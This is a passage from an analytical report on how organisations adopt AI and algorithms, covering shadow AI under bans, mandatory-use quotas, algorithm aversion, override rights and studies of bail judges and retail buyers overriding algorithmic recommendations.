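Here *B* is the benefit per task, which rises with the firm's investment in training and integration (*E*) and with the clarity of its communication (*S*). The cost to the employee, *c*, falls as trust (θ) rises, because people who trust their leaders worry less that an early mistake will harm their career. Clear communication and trust both raise *a*. The model does not include strictness, but a strict rule would cap *a*, and clearer communication would not raise that cap.

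Middle managers can also weaken a plan from head office. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. A video about AI displacing workers lowered managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, compared with a neutral video about AI companies. A video about productivity gains had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers were already optimistic. The experiment measured intentions just after the video, and real decisions may differ. Still, it suggests that if head office presents AI mainly as a way to cut staff, it could lose the support of the managers who must introduce it. Managers who reported clearer AI policies at their firm were also keener on AI, although this is only a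 correlation, as in the Gallup data.

### How bans and slow approval produce shadow AI

When an organisation bans an AI tool, employees still have the work that made it useful, so some may keep using it in secret. For example, an insurer might forbid public chatbots while a claims handler still has 30 letters to write each day. The handler drafts the difficult ones with a chatbot on their phone and tells nobody, because admitting it would risk a reprimand. Colleagues who do the same also keep quiet. Head office sees no chatbot traffic on its network and concludes that the ban is working, so it has no reason to buy a safer tool or train staff to check what a chatbot writes.

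Slow approval can have the same result as a ban. If a request for a tool takes three months, the handler's letters are due long before the answer arrives. Asking also draws attention to the handler, who may decide it is safer to use the tool without permission.

The handler's choice can be written as a comparison. Let *v* be what the employee gains each month from the unapproved tool compared with the best approved way of working, *p* the chance that the employer finds out, and *F* the cost of punishment to the employee. The employee uses the tool if

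*v* > *p* × *F*

If the tool saves six hours a month, which the employee values at $20 each, *v* is $120. With a 5 per cent chance of a punishment that would cost the employee $1,000, the expected penalty is $50, so the employee uses the tool. If the company then supplies an approved tool that saves five of the six hours, *v* falls to $20 and the employee has no reason to take the risk. Blocking chatbots on company computers can also work, because retyping everything on a phone takes time, which reduces *v*. A written ban alone changes only *F*, and it does little if the employer rarely finds out.

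*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026), a review of 30 studies and standards, found that employees turn to personal accounts when approved tools are slow, unavailable or unsuited to the task. It also found that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make employees hide experiments they had been doing openly.

Many employees hide their use of AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its figures on work come from more than 32,000 employees, 58 per cent of whom used AI at work. Seventy per cent used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer, with some using both. Forty-four per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their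 organisation's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use. The figures do not compare companies that banned AI with companies that allowed it, so they cannot show how much of this behaviour the bans caused.

Bello and Hastings also built a model in which prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. They rank companies on five levels, from a ban to fully developed oversight, and calculate what share of the recommended safeguards a company cannot enforce when staff use personal accounts:

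gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9*c*)

where *c* is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the company has in place, such as software that stops staff uploading confidential files. With three of the seven the gap is 0.47, and with all seven it is 0.08. They define the lowest level as a written ban with no technical controls. There *c* is zero, so the gap stays at 0.77 however employees respond to the ban. The result therefore follows from the definition. A ban that a company enforced with web filters would have a smaller gap in the same formula.

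Bello and Hastings call the model directional rather than empirical, and it does not represent employees' behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) still cites the model's result to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. The claim is plausible, but the interviews and surveys support it better than the model does.

### What shadow AI costs

The most obvious harm is leaked data. In May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that an unauthorised AI application had exposed customer information, apparently because an employee had used it for work. The bank's report to the US securities regulator lists customers' names, social security numbers and dates of birth among the disclosed data (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). According to *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026), this was the first report to the regulator of a material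 cybersecurity incident involving shadow AI. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data, according to Bello and Hastings.

In 2023, within about 20 days of Samsung allowing ChatGPT, three engineers had entered confidential material into it, including source code for the company's semiconductor business. Samsung responded with a ban. The case is often used as an example of shadow AI, although Samsung had permitted the tool. It shows that employees can leak data when a company permits a tool without safeguards, but it does not show what the ban achieved.

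Hidden use of AI also makes errors harder to catch. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of people said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People make such mistakes with approved tools too, but an employee who is hiding the use of a chatbot cannot easily ask a colleague to check its output, and a supervisor who believes that a person wrote a letter will not look for the errors that chatbots make. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed sanctions. Software that detects data leaks would not have caught the problem, because no confidential data had leaked.

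Shadow AI also leaves the organisation without a record. If a customer disputes a claims letter a year later, the insurer may be unable to find out which system drafted it or what information the handler had entered. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, make the problem harder. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent acts with its user's permissions and can leave behind scripts unknown to the IT department. They built software to detect agents on Windows computers, and a single scan had about a one in three chance of catching an agent that ran intermittently.

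Estimates of the financial cost come mainly from IBM, which sells security products. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on a study of 602 breached organisations that the Ponemon Institute conducted and IBM sponsored. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports from the same data that 43 per cent of organisations had an incident involving shadow AI, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and that breaches involving it averaged $5.39 million. The overall average includes those breaches, so comparing the two figures understates the difference. If they made up 43 per cent of the total, the other breaches averaged about $4.69 million, or about $0.7 million less.

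Shadow AI may not account for all of that gap, because large companies may have both more unapproved use and more customer records to lose. ComplexDiscovery adds that the organisations were not a random sample and reported on themselves, and that the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from accounts. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures do not show how likely shadow AI is to cause one.

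### When unapproved use is the larger danger

The case for strict control is strongest where one mistake can harm many people or where the law requires detailed records. In the model of delegation, these are cases where *H*, the harm that one department's choice does to others, is large. For example, a water network operator gains little from a faster report if the engineer writing it has pasted the layout of the network's control systems into a public chatbot.

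Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of the 27 described shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, as common, and one estimated that it involved "close to 80 or 90% of people". Even administrators with wide access to company systems used unapproved tools. Australian law requires these operators to report incidents and manage risks, but unrecorded use of AI makes it harder to work out what went wrong after an incident. An operator can then appear to comply without having the records to prove it.

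The one operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked all unapproved tools early. This is the study's best evidence that a ban can work if the company enforces it technically before habits form. However, it is a single case, and the person interviewed could not see what employees did on their own phones. Supplying an approved tool may not be enough to stop shadow AI, because participants said it continued after their organisations had done so. The approved tools may have been worse than the public ones, which would leave *v* high in the comparison above.

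The interviewees reported no major incidents and no use of AI in safety-critical functions, so the harms they described were mostly ones that might happen in the future. For work of this kind, the evidence on balance supports blocking unapproved tools and providing an approved one that is good enough to use. An office with little confidential data would gain less from blocking, and it would lose the small discoveries employees make when they experiment.

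### Requiring employees to use AI

Some companies have the opposite problem, an approved tool that few employees use. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. In the first month, 14.8 per cent of employees tried it. From April 2025, the company required about 5,000 employees to each submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2 per cent of their monthly pay.

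The rule brought in new users. In April, 31 per cent of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9 per cent did so in May. But much of the use was only for show. Twelve per cent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and activity rose sharply as the end of the month approached. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and classified 31 per cent as either exact repeats or unrelated to work. The company would have missed this if it had looked only at the number of users or queries.

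After employees complained about how long the target took to meet, head office cut it to 100 in July. The memo was informal, so some branches applied the change at once while others waited for confirmation, and 15 branches kept the old target until the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare branches that had switched with branches that had not. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent. About 90 per cent of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

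The increase in sales is surprisingly large. Even if each of the 29 queries had taken five minutes, dropping them would have saved less than two and a half hours, or about 1.5 per cent of a working month. Staff may also have used the assistant better, and Gong and colleagues did find more queries of the most relevant kind. However, branches chose when to switch, and those that switched early may have differed in other ways, although sales in both groups had followed similar trends before the change. No branch dropped the requirement, so the study compares a high target with a lower one and cannot show whether the company would have done better without any target.

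Some companies set a target for output instead of use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured this by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the product, that each engineer completed per month. It paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

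Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. By the tenth month, output across the company had roughly doubled. The announcement may have prompted developers to start, but He and colleagues could not separate its effect from other company-wide changes at the time. The size of the gain is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

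As the amount of code grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated tools reviewed more of the code than people did. The rate at which developers had to undo or repair changes stayed flat, so the lighter human review had not yet visibly reduced quality.

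## Whether people use an algorithm more when they can override it

Requiring people to use an AI tool does not ensure that they act on its output. The Chinese medical-device company's monthly target, for instance, did not oblige employees to follow the answers they received. Letting people override an algorithm may persuade those who distrust it to use it, but it also lets them replace good decisions with worse ones. The effect on quality therefore depends on whether the gain from wider use is larger than the loss from bad overrides.

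### Why people reject a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term and reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how successful real business students had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round of 15 students, one group saw the model's accuracy, another saw their own, and a third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

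People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants who saw results from both the model and a person were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 per cent of them saw it do better. Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, so they did not dislike algorithms in general.

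Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people react to mistakes. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. Even participants who were equally confident in both usually bet on the person. This is a problem for employers because staff who use a system every day will see it make mistakes.

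Later experiments found that the effect disappears as the errors people see the AI make become smaller (*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*). *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public as they identified aircraft with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. That difference depends partly on how often the AI is right, because more accurate AI gives people more chances to reject correct advice.

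### Permission to make small changes

In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more likely to use an algorithm if they had some control over it. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles in a maths test. All of them knew that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. This rose to 76 per cent when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

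In an online experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly affected how many chose the model. The share was 47 per cent when they could not adjust its forecasts, 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. On average, participants changed forecasts by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2. All three groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more of them used it. An organisation might therefore gain most of the increase in uptake from a narrow override right, which limits the damage a bad override can do.

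People also seem to want control over advice from other people. In a supplementary experiment, letting participants adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision to anyone else.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 180 participants. Of those who could make limited changes, 73.9 per cent chose the model, against 51.1 per cent of those who could not. Some participants also saw how the model worked, which was expected to increase its use. Of these, 63.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment might show a small benefit from explanation, but probably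 one much smaller than the benefit from control.

### When higher uptake comes with worse decisions

Letting people override an algorithm can increase its use and still make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used a similar maths-test task in an online experiment with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the estimate as their answer, while the other could change it without limit. Being able to change the estimate raised the share of choices that went to the algorithm from 66 to 73 per cent, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

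Two features of the design probably explain why most people preferred the algorithm even when they could not change its estimates. Participants received no feedback during the task, so they never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They were also choosing between two advisers, so overconfidence in their own judgement could not affect the choice.

Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but they were not good at finding the worst ones. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and when they did change an estimate, they corrected the large errors by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an emergency brake. However, participants had only the student profile that the algorithm had used. The largest errors would tend to be for students whose scores did not fit their profiles, which participants could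 not tell from the profile. A reviewer with information the algorithm lacked might do better.

This loss of accuracy contrasts with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could adjust the model performed better. The results differ because of what happened when people rejected the algorithm. In the earlier experiments, they fell back on their own, less accurate forecasts, so higher uptake prevented many errors. In Zurich, they received an equally accurate estimate from someone else, so higher uptake could not improve accuracy, and bad changes reduced it.

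*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports an experiment in which, on average, 82 per cent of participants adopted a pricing algorithm when they could override it, against 53 per cent when they could only delegate fully. Each of these groups had 100 participants, and another 100 set prices without the algorithm. Pairs of participants acted as rival firms selling the same product over five games of many rounds each. The algorithm had learned to charge the price that gave the two firms the highest joint profit, and to punish a rival that undercut it. Adoption fell by about 2 percentage points per game when participants could override the algorithm and by about 5 under full delegation.

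Firms did not earn more when the right to override led more participants to use the algorithm. If both firms delegated fully, each earned 120 units a round, but if both used the algorithm with a right to override, each earned about 69. Participants often departed from the recommended price, which set off long periods of low prices. Over all rounds, the average market price was about 2.2 with overrides and 2.95 with full delegation, compared with 2.8 when nobody had an algorithm. The overrides benefited the firms' customers because the algorithm was good at keeping prices high.

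A firm that delegated fully to the algorithm while its rival did not earned only 57 units a round, against the rival's 95. Some rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm, even though they would have earned more by cooperating with it, and this probably discouraged people from delegating again. The 82 per cent overstates how far people relied on the algorithm, because those who adopted it could still ignore its advice in every round.

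### How much uptake must rise

A calculation with invented numbers shows when an override right improves decisions overall. Suppose that an insurer's claims handlers decide 20 per cent of claims wrongly when they work alone. An algorithm gets 10 per cent wrong, and the algorithm with handlers' overrides gets 13 per cent wrong. If overrides are forbidden and handlers use the algorithm for half of the claims, the average error is

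0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

If an override right raises uptake to 80 per cent, the average error is

0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 20% = 14.4%

The overrides add three percentage points to the error rate on claims that handlers decide with the algorithm, but the company still does slightly better. With overrides, the average error rate is 20 − 7*U* per cent, where *U* is the share of claims decided with the algorithm. This is below 15 per cent only if *U* exceeds about 71 per cent.

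More generally, let *h* be the error rate of people alone, *a* that of the algorithm and *o* that of the algorithm with overrides. If uptake is *U*₀ without overrides and *U*₁ with them, the override right improves decisions when

*U*₁ / *U*₀ > (*h* − *a*) / (*h* − *o*)

In the insurer's case the right-hand side is 10/7, so uptake must rise by at least 43 per cent of its starting level. If handlers would use the algorithm for more than 70 per cent of claims without an override right, adding a right that loses three points cannot be worthwhile, because uptake would have to exceed 100 per cent.

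The same condition means that a share *U*₀ / *U*₁ of the algorithm's advantage over people must remain after the overrides. The experiments imply quite different values for this share.

| Experiment | Uptake without overrides | Uptake with overrides | Share of advantage that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people | 32% | 76% | 42% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 816 people | 47% | 70% | 67% |
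| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* | 51% | 74% | 69% |
| *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* | 53% | 82% | 65% |

The insurer's overrides preserve 70 per cent of the advantage (7 of the 10 points), so they would be worthwhile in every row, though only narrowly in two.

A further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests how much of a model's advantage remains when people can adjust its forecasts. After a first round of forecasts, 818 people chose a method for the second. Those who used only their own forecasts were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model unchanged by 18.2. People who adjusted the model freely were wrong by 20.3, so they kept about two-thirds of its advantage. People who could adjust by no more than 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 and kept all of it. At the uptake levels in the table, free adjustment would roughly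 break even on accuracy in most rows, and limited adjustment would clearly improve it. Because people chose their own method, the groups may also have differed in skill.

The calculation assumes that the people who refuse the algorithm are as error-prone as everyone else. If the handlers who refuse it are the insurer's best and get only 12 per cent of claims wrong, persuading them to accept an algorithm they can override raises their error rate to 13 per cent.

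It also assumes that each decision stands alone. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who sometimes follows an algorithm's plan and otherwise keeps to their usual practice. When decisions build on each other, the mixture can be worse than either the plan or the usual practice alone, even if the person rarely departs from the plan. For example, software might let stock run low because it plans a large delivery on Friday. If a manager who never orders on Fridays cancels the delivery, the shelves are empty by the weekend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend testing an algorithm at several levels of compliance before introducing it, since a plan that is best when people follow it fully may be poor when they follow it half the time.

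### Drivers and vending-machine workers

Workers often have reasons to reject an algorithm that do not apply to laboratory participants. In a field study also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a large Asian ride-hailing platform that recommended where drivers should go to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something different. Greater experience and good results from the algorithm made drivers less likely to copy their peers and more likely to follow its recommendations. Seeing an algorithm at work can therefore increase or reduce its use, depending on the results.

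Drivers who refused the recommendations may have judged their own interests correctly. The recommendations were designed for efficiency across the whole platform, which may require sending a car to a quiet district where its driver earns less. Refusing for that reason would not be algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also recognise "softer" forms, in which people prefer human decisions without clear evidence about whether humans or algorithms perform better, and this may describe the drivers more accurately.

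In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment in a Japanese drinks vending-machine business, where software advised workers on which products to stock. On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, but they became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. According to a 2022 summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST, the workers had an incentive to raise sales but resisted mainly because following the advice meant more work.

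An override right does not reduce extra work. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review that lists five causes of algorithm aversion, and lack of perceived control is only one. The others include false expectations of the algorithm and a lack of incentives to use it. Kawaguchi's result also suggests that, as an alternative to overrides, a company can ask for workers' forecasts before the algorithm decides. This gives workers some influence and may bring their private information into the decision.

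### When the employer can require use

The trade-off disappears if the employer can make everyone use the algorithm. With 100 per cent uptake and no overrides, the insurer's error rate falls to 10 per cent, lower than with any override right in the example. Compulsory use is easiest to enforce where software can carry out the decision itself, such as changing a price in an online shop, and harder where a person must act on it, as when the platform needs somebody to drive the car to the quiet district. *i-Rebalance* (2024), which proposes a system for directing such drivers, argues that compulsory instructions would make the work unpleasant and cause drivers to leave. That is plausible for drivers who can switch to a rival platform, but the argument is not based on a measured effect.

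In the experiment with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues required half of the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round. These participants made smaller errors than those who could adjust the forecasts freely, but they were less satisfied. When participants chose a method for the second round, only 12 per cent of those who had been required to use the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust it. The people required to use the model may have been less willing to rely fully on it later partly because they had made no forecasts themselves and so had no feedback on their own errors.

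Compulsion can also make the work feel less worthwhile. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. The AI let them choose from one, two, four or all six possible actions. People with a single permitted action made better decisions, because that action was always correct. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or more options, and the gap grew as the task went on. Two options were enough to avoid much of this loss, just as being able to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles was enough to make people choose the forecasting model. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes and used an AI that was always right, so it cannot show how staff would react over months to a system that is sometimes wrong.

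People who cannot openly override an algorithm may find other ways to influence it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the details to influence those decisions. Workers can also learn from each other how a system behaves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) found that Uber and Lyft drivers used online forums to make sense of the algorithms that assigned and evaluated their work.

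Requiring staff to use an algorithm can bring no benefit if they secretly resist it. Suppose the insurer forbids overrides, and handlers respond by distorting the details of 30 per cent of claims. If the algorithm then gets 20 per cent of those claims wrong, the average error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%, the same as if every handler had used the algorithm with the right to override it. Allowing overrides would at least have left a record of which claims the handlers had changed.

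## What overrides do to the quality of decisions

Overrides lowered the insurer's accuracy by three percentage points in the earlier example, but they can also improve decisions. When a person replaces an algorithm's decision, private information tends to make the result better, while bias, pressure from other people, and noise (variation in judgement unrelated to the case) tend to make it worse.

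Common sense is sometimes enough to improve on an algorithm's decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that algorithms tracking competitors' prices once priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices would have been right to override them, but most overrides are harder to judge.

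### When an override helps on average

The value of an override right depends on the average gain across the cases people change, since the cases they leave alone add nothing. Suppose a manager changes 100 discounts in a month, and 30 of the changes add $50 of profit each while the other 70 lose $30 each. The company loses $600, or $6 per override, even though the manager can honestly recall 30 successes.

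If the decision is a yes or a no, and all errors are equally serious, overrides reduce errors only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases that people changed. That is hard to achieve when the algorithm is good. If it is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, a person who overrides at random will reverse four correct decisions for every error they correct.

Where the decision is an amount, such as a discount, the comparison of squared errors works as in the model of delegation. If the software's discounts miss the best ones by a standard deviation of *m* percentage points, and the manager's own have random errors with a standard deviation of *n* and a constant bias of *b*, the manager's choice is better on average if

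*n*² + *b*² < *m*²

For example, a manager with a random error of 8 points and no bias has an expected loss of 64. For boots that have sold for years, the software may miss by only 5 points, a loss of 25, so the manager's override makes the decision worse. For a new style with no sales history, the software may miss by 15 points, a loss of 225, so the same manager's override greatly improves the decision. But if the manager also habitually discounts 14 points too much, the manager's loss rises to 260, and the override makes the decision worse even for the new style.

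A smaller change is safer. If the manager moved only halfway from the software's discount to their own, and the two made unrelated errors, the loss on the old boots would be (25 + 64)/4, or about 22, slightly less than the software's 25.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses mathematically what happens when a person does no more than cap an algorithm's decision. In its example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, but the station manager sets a limit of $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm's decisions get closer and closer to the best one as its data grow, such a cap usually adds nothing once data are plentiful. The cap can help if the algorithm ignores competitors, makes a wrong assumption about how demand responds to price, or learns from faulty data. The paper also describes a study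 of a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault sometimes gave the software incorrect inputs. Staff were more likely to override the risk scores that were wrong.

### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go free until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. A simple points system scored this risk from facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release, and released 54 per cent of those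 recommended for detention.

The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct. Evaluating the algorithm only on released defendants could make it look better than it is, because judges may have detained the riskiest people with low scores. Judges also differ in leniency, and a judge who overrides the algorithm to release more people is not necessarily worse at predicting who will offend.

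Angelova and colleagues accounted for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge with an algorithm that released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, they needed to know how everyone below a given score would behave if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so every judge faced a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody below the score, that judge's record would supply the answer. Few judges were that lenient at the higher scores. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. For the whole population, the line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 per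 cent. They repeated this for a range of scores, which produced an algorithmic misconduct rate for every release rate. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

and a positive Δ means that the judge did worse.

On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 69 per cent estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everybody. On average, therefore, judges did not detain the riskier defendants.

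The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They also tended to be fairer, meaning that they released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk at more similar rates than the algorithm would have.

The main finding does not depend heavily on how the researchers drew the line. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when they counted only violent offences or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, which suggests that the judges did not do worse simply because they had other goals, such as preventing violent crime above all. Against a more advanced machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

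The judges had few chances to gather private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions during it. Judges who spoke to defendants at length might make better overrides, although they would also form more irrelevant impressions that could influence them.

### How the better judges differed

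The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably adding useful private information. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise.

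The written report contained details that the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted risk well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant posed a threat to others, even though these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and financial resources when they set bail, and less on race.

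The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime after being released before trial, usually by another judge. For the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, and then it returned to normal. The better judges hardly changed. Most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm had rated low-risk, and the misconduct rate among those released barely moved.

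The differences between judges persisted. When a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. Neither years of experience nor a law degree detectably predicted performance. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 points less likely to be among the better judges.

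### New and old car parts

The retailer whose buyers rejected more than half of its software's proposals to drop products was a chain selling replacement car parts. For each product, the company followed the software in about 15 per cent of its stores, chosen at random, and followed the buyers in the rest. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

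Overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. This fits the boots example. The software makes larger errors on growing products because they have little sales history, while a merchant may know that a car model is selling well and will soon need spare parts. In a typical store, merchants gained roughly three times as much on a growing product as they lost on an older one. Overrides still lowered profit overall, so growing products must have been a small minority of those the software recommended dropping.

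A later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, had the opposite result. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that an algorithm used to set stock levels. Letting them do so raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software. A plausible reason is that merchants know something about demand but are poor at turning that knowledge into a stock level, which also depends on costs and other uses for the money. The two experiments covered different decisions, so the contrast does not prove that changing inputs is better than changing outputs.

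Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole studied stocking decisions at a large car-parts retailer, possibly the one already mentioned, and described the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. In one product category, managers overrode the model in about 48 per cent of decisions. They overrode it wrongly in 38 per cent of all decisions, and in another 10 per cent they accepted a recommendation they could probably have improved.

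These figures imply that only about one override in five was right, and that the model alone would have made the right decision about 80 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent when managers could override it. The managers corrected about half of the model's errors but also overturned almost half of its good recommendations, which is close to what random overrides would achieve.

Choi and colleagues nevertheless found that managers' judgement improved decisions when the model had little historical data, as with new products, and when demand was volatile. Managers seemed only slightly aware of this. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, a rise of about two percentage points from an override rate of 48 per cent. Managers might do much better if they left established parts to the model and spent the time on new ones.

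Outside pressure made the overrides worse. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who watched their cash closely and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores than for the company's own, but 37 per cent of their overrides for independent stores removed a part the model had recommended, compared with 7 per cent for company stores. Many of the parts removed for independent stores would probably have sold.

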